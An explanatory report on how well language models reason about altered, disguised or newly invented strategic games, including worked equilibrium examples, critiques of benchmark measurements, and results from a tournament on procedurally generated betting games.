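# How well language models handle unfamiliar strategic problems, and how long their limits may last

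## What separates routine from non-formulaic strategic reasoning?

Strategic reasoning means choosing what to do when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Bidders in an auction do this, as do firms setting prices against a rival and footballers choosing a side of the goal for a penalty. Solving a sudoku doesn't require it, because the puzzle doesn't change in response to the solver. Game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies such situations, has produced about eighty years of textbooks, lecture notes and worked exercises. Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on text that includes much of this material.

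Language models can recite the theory, and they often play well-known games competently. Whether they do as well on problems the textbooks don't cover is a harder question, and even stating it takes some care. Here, a strategic task is routine if a model's training data cover both its rules and a good method for it well, and non-formulaic if no known method solves it.

### Games, equilibria and opponents

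In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoffs from every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, and it may involve chance. In matching pennies, two people each show a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. If either player favours heads, the other can exploit it, so the safe plan is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Theorists call this a mixed strategy. A best response is the strategy with the highest average payoff, given what the player expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

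Unlike chess, in which both players see the whole board, poker is a game of imperfect information, meaning that something relevant is hidden from at least one player. Poker players have to guess at each other's cards, and every bet they make reveals something about their own. If a player bets high only on strong hands, opponents soon stop calling, so good play has to include some bluffing.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play protects a player against even the strongest opponent, but it does not fully exploit a weak one. That requires opponent modelling, which means inferring what another player believes or will do and acting on it. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) divide strategic thinking into forming a belief about the other players, evaluating the possible actions, and choosing one. They point out that always playing the equilibrium does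 not by itself show that a model is thinking strategically, since the equilibrium strategy may be a poor reply to an opponent who thinks only a step or two ahead.

Opponent modelling can be defined strictly or loosely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used two language models to label about 3,200 short rationales that other models had written for their moves. Google's Gemini counted a rationale as opponent modelling only if it contained an explicit hypothesis about the other player's type, while Anthropic's model counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves. A reported rate of opponent modelling therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard was used. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) partly avoids this problem by separately scoring whether a model predicts the opponent's action, how it responds, and what it earns.

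### Rock-paper-scissors with one number changed

The well-known equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors is to play each move one third of the time. In a modified version, a win with rock earns 2 points and any other win earns 1. The loser loses as many points as the winner earns, and ties score zero. A player's payoffs are as follows.

| Player's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
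|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average the player earns 2s − p with rock, r − s with paper, and p − 2r with scissors. The game treats both sides alike, so each side can at least break even, and an equilibrium mix must keep all three averages at or below zero. That gives 2s ≤ p, r ≤ s and p ≤ 2r. Together, these conditions give 2s ≤ p ≤ 2r ≤ 2s, so all three must be equalities. Hence p = 2r and s = r, and since the probabilities add up to 1, r + 2r + r = 1. The equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4.

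Although rock has become more valuable, its share falls from a third to a quarter, and only paper, which beats rock, is played more often. A player who follows the natural hunch and plays rock more often gets the problem wrong, as does a player who changes nothing.

What does it cost to recite "one third each"? Against an opponent who always plays rock, the reciter ties a third of the time, wins 1 point a third of the time and loses 2 points a third of the time. The average is (0 + 1 − 2)/3, a loss of 1/3 of a point a round, or 20 points over 60 rounds. The equilibrium mix earns (1/4 × 0) + (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × −2) = 0 against the same opponent. A player who notices the pattern and answers with paper every time earns a full point a round. (Against an opponent who always plays scissors the reciter actually gains 1/3 of a point. Reciting is a weakness for others to exploit, not a guaranteed loss.)

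In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) gave Mistral v0.3 a version of rock-paper-scissors that raised the prize for winning with paper instead of rock. The right mix is then 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors. Asked to choose its move by writing a program, the model wrote one that chose evenly among the three and printed the old stake of one dollar for every win. This result dates from June 2024, which is old for this field, so it is more useful as a clear example of the error than as evidence about current models.

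### Why training favours the familiar

Developers first pretrain the model. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to each possible next token. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. Such text very often gives "one third each" as the answer to rock-paper-scissors, but it hardly ever mentions a version in which a win with rock scores double. Because a question about the altered game differs from the ordinary question by only a few words, the usual answer remains a strong candidate.

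A later stage of training uses checkable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model is trained to make text like the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The thinking budget is the amount of such text a model may produce. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, note that reasoning models improved quickly where feedback is verifiable, as in coding and mathematics. But the method needs many problems whose answers a program can mark. It helps much less where nobody can write such a program, and the problems it uses tend to resemble one another.

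A model trained on thousands of exercises may have learned the method as well as the answers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six current models a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on one side rises to four or eight times a base amount. Foster then read a random sample of the replies. Every sampled reply from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B worked out the equilibrium mix for the changed prizes, then picked a single action instead of randomizing. Because these models failed after doing the calculation, "reciting" old answers does not describe their failure. Economists have known this game since 2001, so it is unfamiliar only by comparison with the textbook version.

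### Three ways for a task to be non-formulaic

A task can lack an established method because its rules are new. The altered rock-paper-scissors is a mild case, and a card game invented last week is a stronger one.

A strategic problem can also lack a standard method, even though everyone understands the rules. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts business strategy into four levels. At the first, a firm forecasts what will happen if a trend continues. At the second, it estimates the effect of a familiar action, such as spending more on marketing. At the third, it uses analogy to project the effect of something it has never tried. The essay's example is Apple, which had gained from designing its own smartphone chips and reasoned that the same would work for laptops. At the fourth, the firm has to construct a new account of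 cause and effect that would make a desired outcome possible. Statistics textbooks cover forecasting in detail, but there is advice and hardly any procedure for building a new account of a market.

Finally, nobody may be able to check the answer. Philosophical questions are the clearest examples. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no agreed method, though argument can still make progress on it. Such questions also arise in strategy. When a game has several equilibria, the players can use mathematics to list them but not to decide which one is fair.

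These properties come apart, as a few cases make plain.

| Task | Are the rules new? | Is a standard method missing? | Are answers hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rock-paper-scissors | No | No | No |
| Rock-paper-scissors with rock paying 2 | By one number | No | No |
| A small card game fresh from a program | Yes | No, a computer can solve it | No |
| A firm's entry into an untried kind of market | Partly | Largely | Partly: profits arrive late, once, and mixed with luck |
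| Choosing the fairest of several equilibria | No | Yes | Yes |

The card game in the table is a real case from *GENSTRAT*, in which Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generate new betting games by program and solve 27 of the 50 exactly. The difference matters for training, since developers can reward a model for winning games with unfamiliar rules but cannot reward it in the same way for a good judgement about fairness. *Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that firms will likewise hand over strategic work where they can best measure performance, however shallow the reasoning involved, though this prediction is not yet a finding.

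All three are also matters of degree. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared ordinary tasks with altered versions of them and found that models that did better on the ordinary version mostly did better on the altered one too. It placed reasoning and reciting on a continuum. Novelty also depends on the model, not just the task. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reframed a lopsided matching-pennies game as a choice between launching a luxury product and an affordable one. The game stayed nearly the same, but the models became far less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution. A task is routine for a model only if the model connects it with something it has seen, and outsiders seldom know what a model has seen.

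### The gap, and the distance from humans

From here on, "the gap" means how much worse a model does on non-formulaic strategic tasks than on routine ones, by a stated measure. It does not measure how models compare with people. Suppose a model scores 90 on familiar games and 60 on new ones, while people score 70 and 40. The model beats people at both but still has a gap of 30 points. A model that scores 50 on both has no gap, even though it is worse than the first model at both.

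Experiments support this distinction. In Foster's game, the player whose prize rises should still choose each side half the time, because only the other player's equilibrium mix changes. At the largest prize, the six models, with reasoning switched on, chose the side with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, 96 percent of the human subjects did the same. Both the models and the people were more than 40 percentage points from equilibrium.

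Changing the measure can even reverse a comparison. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used the game worked out above, with 2 points added to every payoff to avoid negative values. It replicated an experiment on people from *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021), whose payoffs distinguish random players from equilibrium players. The people in the original experiment did not follow the equilibrium strategy, and neither did six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Both groups chose the three moves about equally often, so people and models were level when judged against equilibrium play.

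Zheng and colleagues then tested the models against two simple programs that people had also played. One program usually repeated a winning move, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, models beat it by 4.50 wins and people by 2.01. The other program usually repeated a losing move, and after a win switched to the move that its last one beats. People beat it by 6.42 wins, but models lost to it by 6.44. The sample of models was small, with three 50-round matches for each model against each program. The models' even choices are also weaker evidence of recitation than they look, because the prompt did not state the exact payoffs and the models had to learn them from each round's results.

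### What a fair measurement needs

Measuring the gap requires two tasks, one routine and one not, that are otherwise as similar as possible. A low score on an invented game alone might come from bad arithmetic or a confusing prompt. Perfect matching is hard. The altered rock-paper-scissors requires a little algebra that the ordinary game doesn't, at least for anyone who remembers the ordinary answer, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty as well as the novelty. A careful tester would add a well-known problem that needs the same amount of algebra.

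The tester must also check for contamination, the presence of a test or its solution in a model's training data. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) uses existing games that have few written strategy guides. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli made up a payoff table with no story and labeled the actions with letters. Procedural generation goes further by using a program with adjustable settings to produce as many new games as the tester wants. This makes a memorized solution very unlikely, though a model can still apply general knowledge of betting or bluffing to a new game, and most testers want it to. The altered rock-paper-scissors would no longer pass a strict check, since its solution now appears in published papers.

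Models' strategic reasoning can be judged against equilibrium play or human play. Equilibrium is an exact standard, but only for games small enough to solve, and it gives no credit for exploiting a weak opponent. Human play is a more intuitive standard, provided that people and models face the same conditions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) kept the payoffs of its rock-paper-scissors game the same for both, and relabelled the moves for the models in case some tended to choose the word "rock". The conditions still differed, because each person played opponents of three levels of sophistication and each model played only one. Averages can also mislead. In the version of Foster's game where the two actions are equally attractive, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had reversed the order in half of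 the prompts, the average looked like an even mix of the two actions.

Lastly, a reported result should include the model's version, its thinking budget and its harness, which is the software that gives the model inputs, tools and memory during a test. When Foster offered the models a random-number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and its choice frequencies differed from equilibrium by an average of 2.22 percentage points. Perfect play would have differed by 1.9 points through chance alone. Gemma 4 had the same tool but used it in only 7 percent of its decisions after the prize increased, and it stayed about as far from equilibrium as before.

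## What happens when a familiar game is changed or disguised?

Even before any change to the rules, the models of 2024 and 2025 did well in some textbook games and poorly in others.

### Scores on the textbook games

Behavioural economists use a game called the beauty contest to measure how far ahead people think. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and further rounds of this reasoning lead to lower numbers. If everyone follows the reasoning to its end, everyone picks 0, which is the equilibrium. Economists count each round as a step and use the number a player picks to estimate their depth of reasoning.

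Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran this game 100 times with each of six models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, averaged 4.42 steps, compared with 2.39 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same method gives an estimate of zero steps for the people in a classic 1990s experiment, with an upper confidence limit of 1.09.

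The results were less favorable to the models in Kader and Lee's two less common games. In the guessing game, each of two players tries to guess a set multiple of the other's number. Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of Ben's number, while Ben may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times Ann's. If Ann expects Ben to guess 300, the middle of his range, she picks 150. If Ben foresees this, he picks 225, and if Ann foresees that, she picks 112.5. This reasoning ends with Ann at 100 and Ben at 150. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 could not work out the best reply even when the prompt gave them the other player's guess, so Kader and Lee left them out. o1-preview averaged 2.84 steps of this reasoning and people averaged 1.78, though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

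In the money request game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. At equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 must earn the same on average, which requires 5% of requests to be for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. People mostly chose 18 or 17. o1-preview seldom asked for less than 19, and many of its choices looked random, although it had answered every question about the rules correctly. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came close to the human distribution.

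So the models scored best on the beauty contest, the game with the largest literature. That is consistent with reciting published solutions, but the money request game also requires a mixed strategy, which the beauty contest doesn't, so the gap in scores could be due to familiarity, difficulty or both.

### Estimating depth from choices

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 22 language models with a more general measure, the truncated quantal response model. It assumes that players choose actions with higher payoffs more often, but don't always choose the best one ("quantal response"), and that their reasoning stops after a limited number of steps ("truncated").

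The calculation starts by assigning each player a level k. Levels follow a Poisson distribution with average τ (tau), so the share of players at level k is τ^k × e^(−τ) / k!. A level-k player believes that everyone else is at some lower level, and averages over what those levels would do. From this belief the player works out U(a), the expected payoff of each action a. The probability of choosing a is then

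P(a) = exp(γ × k × U(a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(γ × k × U(b))]

where γ (gamma) sets how sharply choices respond to payoffs. Averaging over the levels gives a predicted frequency for each action. Jia and colleagues had each model play each of 13 small games 30 times, then found the τ and γ that made the observed choices most probable. They report τ as the model's depth of reasoning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. At level 0, the exponents are all zero, so the player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A level-1 player assumes the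 opponent chooses this way, and so expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. With γ = 1, this player defects with probability e^3 / (e^3 + e^1.5), or 82 percent. If levels 0 and 1 are equally common, a level-2 player defects with a probability of about 94 percent.

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with o3-mini leading or sharing the lead in seven games, o1 in six and R1 in five. But o1 had a depth of 4.74 in the basic competitive game and only 0.14 in the basic prisoner's dilemma, and a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the gap. The formula treats defection as the sign of depth, so a model that cooperates on purpose, perhaps because it expects a like-minded partner, scores near zero. Four models also share the value 4.225 in both games with uncertain payoffs, which suggests that they all made the same choice every time. If so, the scores are a poor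 measure of how many steps of reasoning each one took.

### Changing the payoffs

Changing the target in the beauty contest from two thirds of the average to four thirds makes the game, if anything, easier. The same reasoning now leads upward from 50 to 67, 89 and then 100, reaching the top of the range in three steps. Yet Kader and Lee found that o1-preview fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95, and the other five models fell to zero. All six had correctly answered questions about the altered rules and had found the best reply to given choices by the other players.

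Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly read about versions in which the numbers go down, and so had learned the direction of the answer along with the method. The fall is strong evidence of recitation in models of that period, because neither a harder calculation nor a misread rule explains it. Over ten rounds with feedback, however, every model except Gemini 1.5 climbed to around 100, so the inability wasn't fixed. People also did poorly on their first attempt at this version, with an estimated 0.36 steps, but they had started from almost nothing in the ordinary one.

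Changing the payoffs had less consistent effects in Jia and colleagues' study. In the high-payoff version of a coordination game, o1's estimated depth fell from 2.80 to 0.63 and Claude 3 Opus's from 3.39 to 1.32, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 3.55 to 4.23. If the models were reciting memorized answers, most of them should have done worse on the altered game. Changes this large in both directions, from 30 trials each, probably reflect how depth was measured as much as they reflect the models.

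Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned a 16-round prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and pays best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 almost always reached the maximum of 96 points against copies of themselves. They may have adapted to the new game or just kept cooperating out of habit, since they had also cooperated in every round of the original. DeepSeek-R1 is a more informative case because it mostly defected against its copies in the original game. In the stag hunt it often scored about 33, close to the 32 points that two players earn by choosing the safe action every time. It may have carried over a habit of defecting, or it may have been cautious, since both players choosing the safe action is also an equilibrium.

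They also ran the prisoner's dilemma with new action names but the same payoffs, and report that stronger models were largely unaffected. The scores can't support this finding, because the stated payoffs allow at most 32 points in 16 rounds against an opponent who always defects, yet the table lists an average of 44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Georgousis and colleagues tested models on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with paper over rock counts triple. Many models still played each move about a third of the time, as in the simpler alteration worked out earlier. The researchers describe good play as a shift toward the moves with higher rewards, but setting the three average payoffs equal gives rock 1/5, paper 1/5 and scissors 3/5. A model that played paper more often would therefore have responded to the change but still been wrong.

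### Changing the story

A tester can also change a game's wording without changing any of its numbers. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma written in two ways. In one prompt, the choices are "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the other, they are to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. Both prompts tell the model to maximize its total points.

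*GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared models' choices when a game was told as a realistic story and when its payoffs were stated explicitly. Across 14 models, adding numerical payoffs to the story raised equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to give way. Choices that maximized the players' combined welfare fell by 10.6 points. Given only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas and no story, the models chose the equilibrium 91 percent of the time on average, with a wide spread.

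*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports a 31-percentage-point difference in cooperation rates between a business setting and sharing with a friend, across three models and four games. The estimate uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new tests, so the size of the difference is doubtful even if its direction is plausible.

These changes in behaviour may not be failures. A bare payoff table looks like a textbook exercise, and the models give the textbook answer, but a story also adds information about what matters. Someone who treats a friend better than a business rival has not misread the game, and a model told to imagine a friend may be responding sensibly when it does the same. The case for a failure is stronger where the prompt says that points are the only goal. Even there, a change in behaviour shows that the wording influenced the choice, not that the model could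 not have found the equilibrium.

### Choosing to randomize

In Foster's matching-pennies test, described earlier, several models calculated the right probabilities but then failed to randomize. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomize from the ability to produce random choices. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, each player picks an unused horse. The player with the faster horse earns a point, and a tie gives each player half a point. Choosing each remaining horse with equal probability is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the software drew a horse at random for the model, which could use it or ignore it.

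Yang scored each choice by comparing two hypotheses, that the model was following the random draw or that it was using its own plan. In the opening round, a match with the draw multiplies the odds in favour of randomizing by 4.6, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.4. The five models included GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. The stronger ones followed the draw mainly when the prompt stated that randomizing evenly was the equilibrium. The weaker ones kept to fixed plans under every prompt, such as sending out the fastest horse early. When the prompt told the old Chinese story behind the game, o4-mini's reasoning began with a guess that the equilibrium was to randomize, then rejected it.

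A model that follows the random draw after reading that it should can take advice, but it may not understand why the advice is right. Against a predictable opponent, though, a well-chosen plan earns more than following the draw, and the stronger models did stop randomizing to exploit the weaker ones.

### Disguising the rules

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game as logical statements and has to work from those alone. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rule texts of 35 games and checked their answers with an exact simulator. This tested whether the models could follow rules, not whether they could choose good moves or win, though a player who cannot tell what a move will do is unlikely to choose well.

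The models predicted the state of the game after one move, listed all legal moves, and predicted the state after several moves. In the hardest task, they also had to supply a legal sequence of moves. The researchers then disguised the rule texts by replacing meaningful names such as "capture" with numbered terms, unrelated dictionary words or random strings, without changing the logic. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct.

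| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| All legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| State after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five moves of the model's own, and the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |
| Five given moves, numbered terms | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
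| Five given moves, dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Five given moves, random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the drop in accuracy from one move to five comes from errors accumulating. A model that gets 95.6 percent of single moves right, and errs independently each time, would complete five in a row about 80 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 73 percent of the time. Some of its errors were also trivial. In one game, it identified the facts correctly but repeatedly broke the required format.

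Świechowski and colleagues also examined how accuracy correlated with 40 structural features of the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be less accurate on games where the rules for the next state were more deeply nested (a correlation of −0.53), and Flash on games with more of these rules (−0.60). Even in chess, a familiar game, Pro produced the complete list of legal moves in only 15 percent of cases.

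They call the effect of the disguise mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lost between 9 and 21 percentage points, but GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its correct answers or more. Since the logic stayed the same, the loss shows that the models relied on the names. They hadn't necessarily memorized the games, because names help anyone keep track of a long deduction, which fits the growth in Pro's loss from the numbered terms, from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. Dictionary words hurt performance more than random strings in nearly every comparison, presumably because words like "chair" or "forest" have associations that conflict with the rules.

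The clearest case of models following prior knowledge instead of the stated rules came from a game called *farmers*. Its undisguised text omits two rules that common sense would suggest, and the Gemini models played as if those rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the omission.

### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

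*Reasoning or Reciting?* popularized the method of altering a known task in 2023. In its chess test, models judged whether a four-move opening was legal, first from the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. A separate question about where those pieces now stood checked whether the models had noticed the change. Across 11 tasks, including addition in base 9, GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually beat chance on the altered version but did consistently worse than on the ordinary one.

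*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that many language models could not consistently beat an opponent who moved at random, which suggests that chess is less routine for them than its fame implies. A famous opening may be routine for a model even when the middle of the same game isn't. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) builds its test on that difference, using three sets of positions under the same rules: 500 that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 that arise after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces scattered over the board.

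In March 2026, with reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2 percent of the well-known positions, 8.2 percent of the randomly played ones and 51.6 percent of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their most robust evidence, since a player who knows the rules should be able to apply them anywhere. The Claude figures need some correction because the researchers counted answers that could not be read as moves as illegal. These were 14.4 percent of its answers across all positions and nearly half of its illegal total, although the overall pattern held when the researchers scored the moves in another notation.

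Scattered positions are also inherently harder. A king placed among enemy pieces is more likely to be in check, which leaves few legal moves. Leela Chess Zero, a dedicated chess program, never moved illegally, but its average loss per move ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) across the three kinds of position. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate novelty from difficulty, and they had no human players for comparison. Difficulty probably explains a good part of the decline in move quality, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model breaks the rules in half of the scattered positions and almost never in the well-known ones.

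More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal. Between minimal and moderate effort, its average loss fell from about 846 centipawns to 299 in scattered positions, with each illegal move counted as 1,000, and from about 51 to 12 in well-known ones. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the ratio of the two losses rose from 16 to 25, and infer that written-out reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. But measured as a difference, the gap shrank by nearly two thirds, from about 795 centipawns to 287. The reasoning used an average of about 17,000 tokens for each scattered position and 3,400 for each well-known one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6 at higher reasoning settings.

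## How well do models play games invented for the test?

The rules of chess appear many times in every model's training data, which helps the model even when the pieces are placed at random. To remove that help, a tester has to invent a new game. Shadarevian and colleagues do this with GENSTRAT, a program that generates two-player card games with betting, and they held a tournament of twelve models on 50 of these games.

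### Building a betting game

Each game has a deck, private hands, chips and a series of phases. A phase may be a betting round, an auction, a round in which both players choose at once, or a chance to look at hidden cards. Conditions such as "if either player holds a pair" determine whether some phases are played. Starting from a numbered random seed, the program first chooses the layout of phases, then the ranks, suits, hand sizes, betting order and scoring. It combines the rule text for each component into the rulebook given to the models. The same seed and settings always produce the same game.

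Random assembly produces many bad games, so the program plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if players average more than ten moves each, if one seat wins more than 65 percent of the deals that have a winner, or if some branch can never occur. It also rejects a game if more than 20 percent of the phases almost never happen, or if more than 40 percent of the conditions are nearly always true or nearly always false. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then chose 50 that differed as much as possible on six rough measures of complexity.

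### One game in detail

Seed 4643 uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. The players, Alice and Bob, each get three cards and 10 chips, and each puts 3 chips into the pot. Alice gets a free look at one of Bob's cards if she holds three clubs or none, and Bob gets a free look at one of Alice's if his cards are all of one suit or include at least two clubs.

In the first betting round, a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack. Each player may then secretly peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip, before both draw a card. In the second betting round, every bet is 1 chip. After that round, if either player holds a pair, both simultaneously choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and chips change hands depending on the combination of choices. If Alice holds a king, each player may then swap a random card with the other. At the showdown,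 players add up their cards' ranks (jack 11, queen 12, king 13), add 3 for a pair of jacks and subtract 3 for every king.

Poker habits are a poor guide in this game. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10, no more than a ten, so king-king-queen scores 32 and loses to jack-jack-ten, which scores 35. Peeking just before the draw risks a chip for information the player is about to get for free. Six of the eight cards are in the players' hands, so the two draws empty the deck, and each player can then work out the other's whole hand by elimination. The second round takes place only if both players have more than 3 chips left. A player who wants to keep a hand hidden can therefore bet 4 or more at the start, and if the other calls, the draw never happens. These points take no advanced mathematics to work out, but a model could not have found them in a published strategy guide.

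### The tournament

Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither could benefit from a better seat. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who their opponent was. The models played 40,412 matches in all.

The scores come from a regression. For a match between models i and j,

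y = α_i − α_j + ε

where y is the chips that i gained minus the chips that j gained, each α (alpha) is a model's strength, and ε (epsilon) is luck. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the results together, with the condition that they add up to zero. Chess ratings work in a similar way, except that they use wins and losses instead of margins. GPT-6 Astra has a strength of +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B has −2.56, so the predicted margin between them is 3.28 chips. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, that means Astra takes about 1.64 chips from Llama per deal. In the 160 pairs of deals that they actually played, the margin averaged 3.20.

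| Model | Strength, all 50 games | 95% interval | Strength, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | +1.10 |
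| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The order of the top models is uncertain because the September models each played only three to five opponents, and Astra's interval overlaps with those of the next three models. Ranking by wins instead of chips also changes the order somewhat, since some models win often but by small margins.

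Thirty-four of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as when a player pays a hidden cost. But both players read the same text, and when the researchers corrected the errors and replayed the games most likely to be affected, no model moved by more than one rank.

### What makes a game hard

Shadarevian and colleagues scored each game on five scales, using simple simulated players and no language models. State space is the number of different situations a player can meet. Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions depends on later events or cards the player can't see. Opponent dependence is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is. Information is how much a player gains by planning around their own cards, and precision is how much a slightly wrong action worsens a player's result.

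Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To see how it is scored, suppose a player can bet or check, and two futures are equally likely. Betting earns 4 chips in the first future and loses 2 in the second, while checking earns nothing in either. The four results have a variance of 4.75. Of this, 0.25 arises because betting is better on average, 2.25 because the first future is better on average, and 2.25 because the advantage of betting over checking changes with the future. The score is that last part as a share of the total, here 47 percent. A high score doesn't always mean that a game rewards planning, since a single bet on which side a hidden coin shows would score 100 percent.

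The researchers also combined the five scales into one complexity score. On the eight most complex games by this score, the gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Llama accounts for much of that gap but not all of the growth, because the gap between Astra and Qwen 3.5, the second-weakest model, also grows from 1.27 chips to 2.74.

The 1.7 figure may be too high for two reasons. First, the weights in the complexity score come from the tournament's own results, so some of the widening is built in. Eight games chosen by temporal contingency alone, without looking at any results, still give a distance of 5.2 chips, but eight chosen by an unweighted average of the five scales give only 3.85. Second, the hard games tend to have larger stakes. The distance grows by a factor of 1.35 when each game's payoffs are divided by how much they vary under random play, and by 1.12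 when distance is measured relative to the variation in the tournament's own margins. Harder games do separate the models more, but perhaps only modestly.

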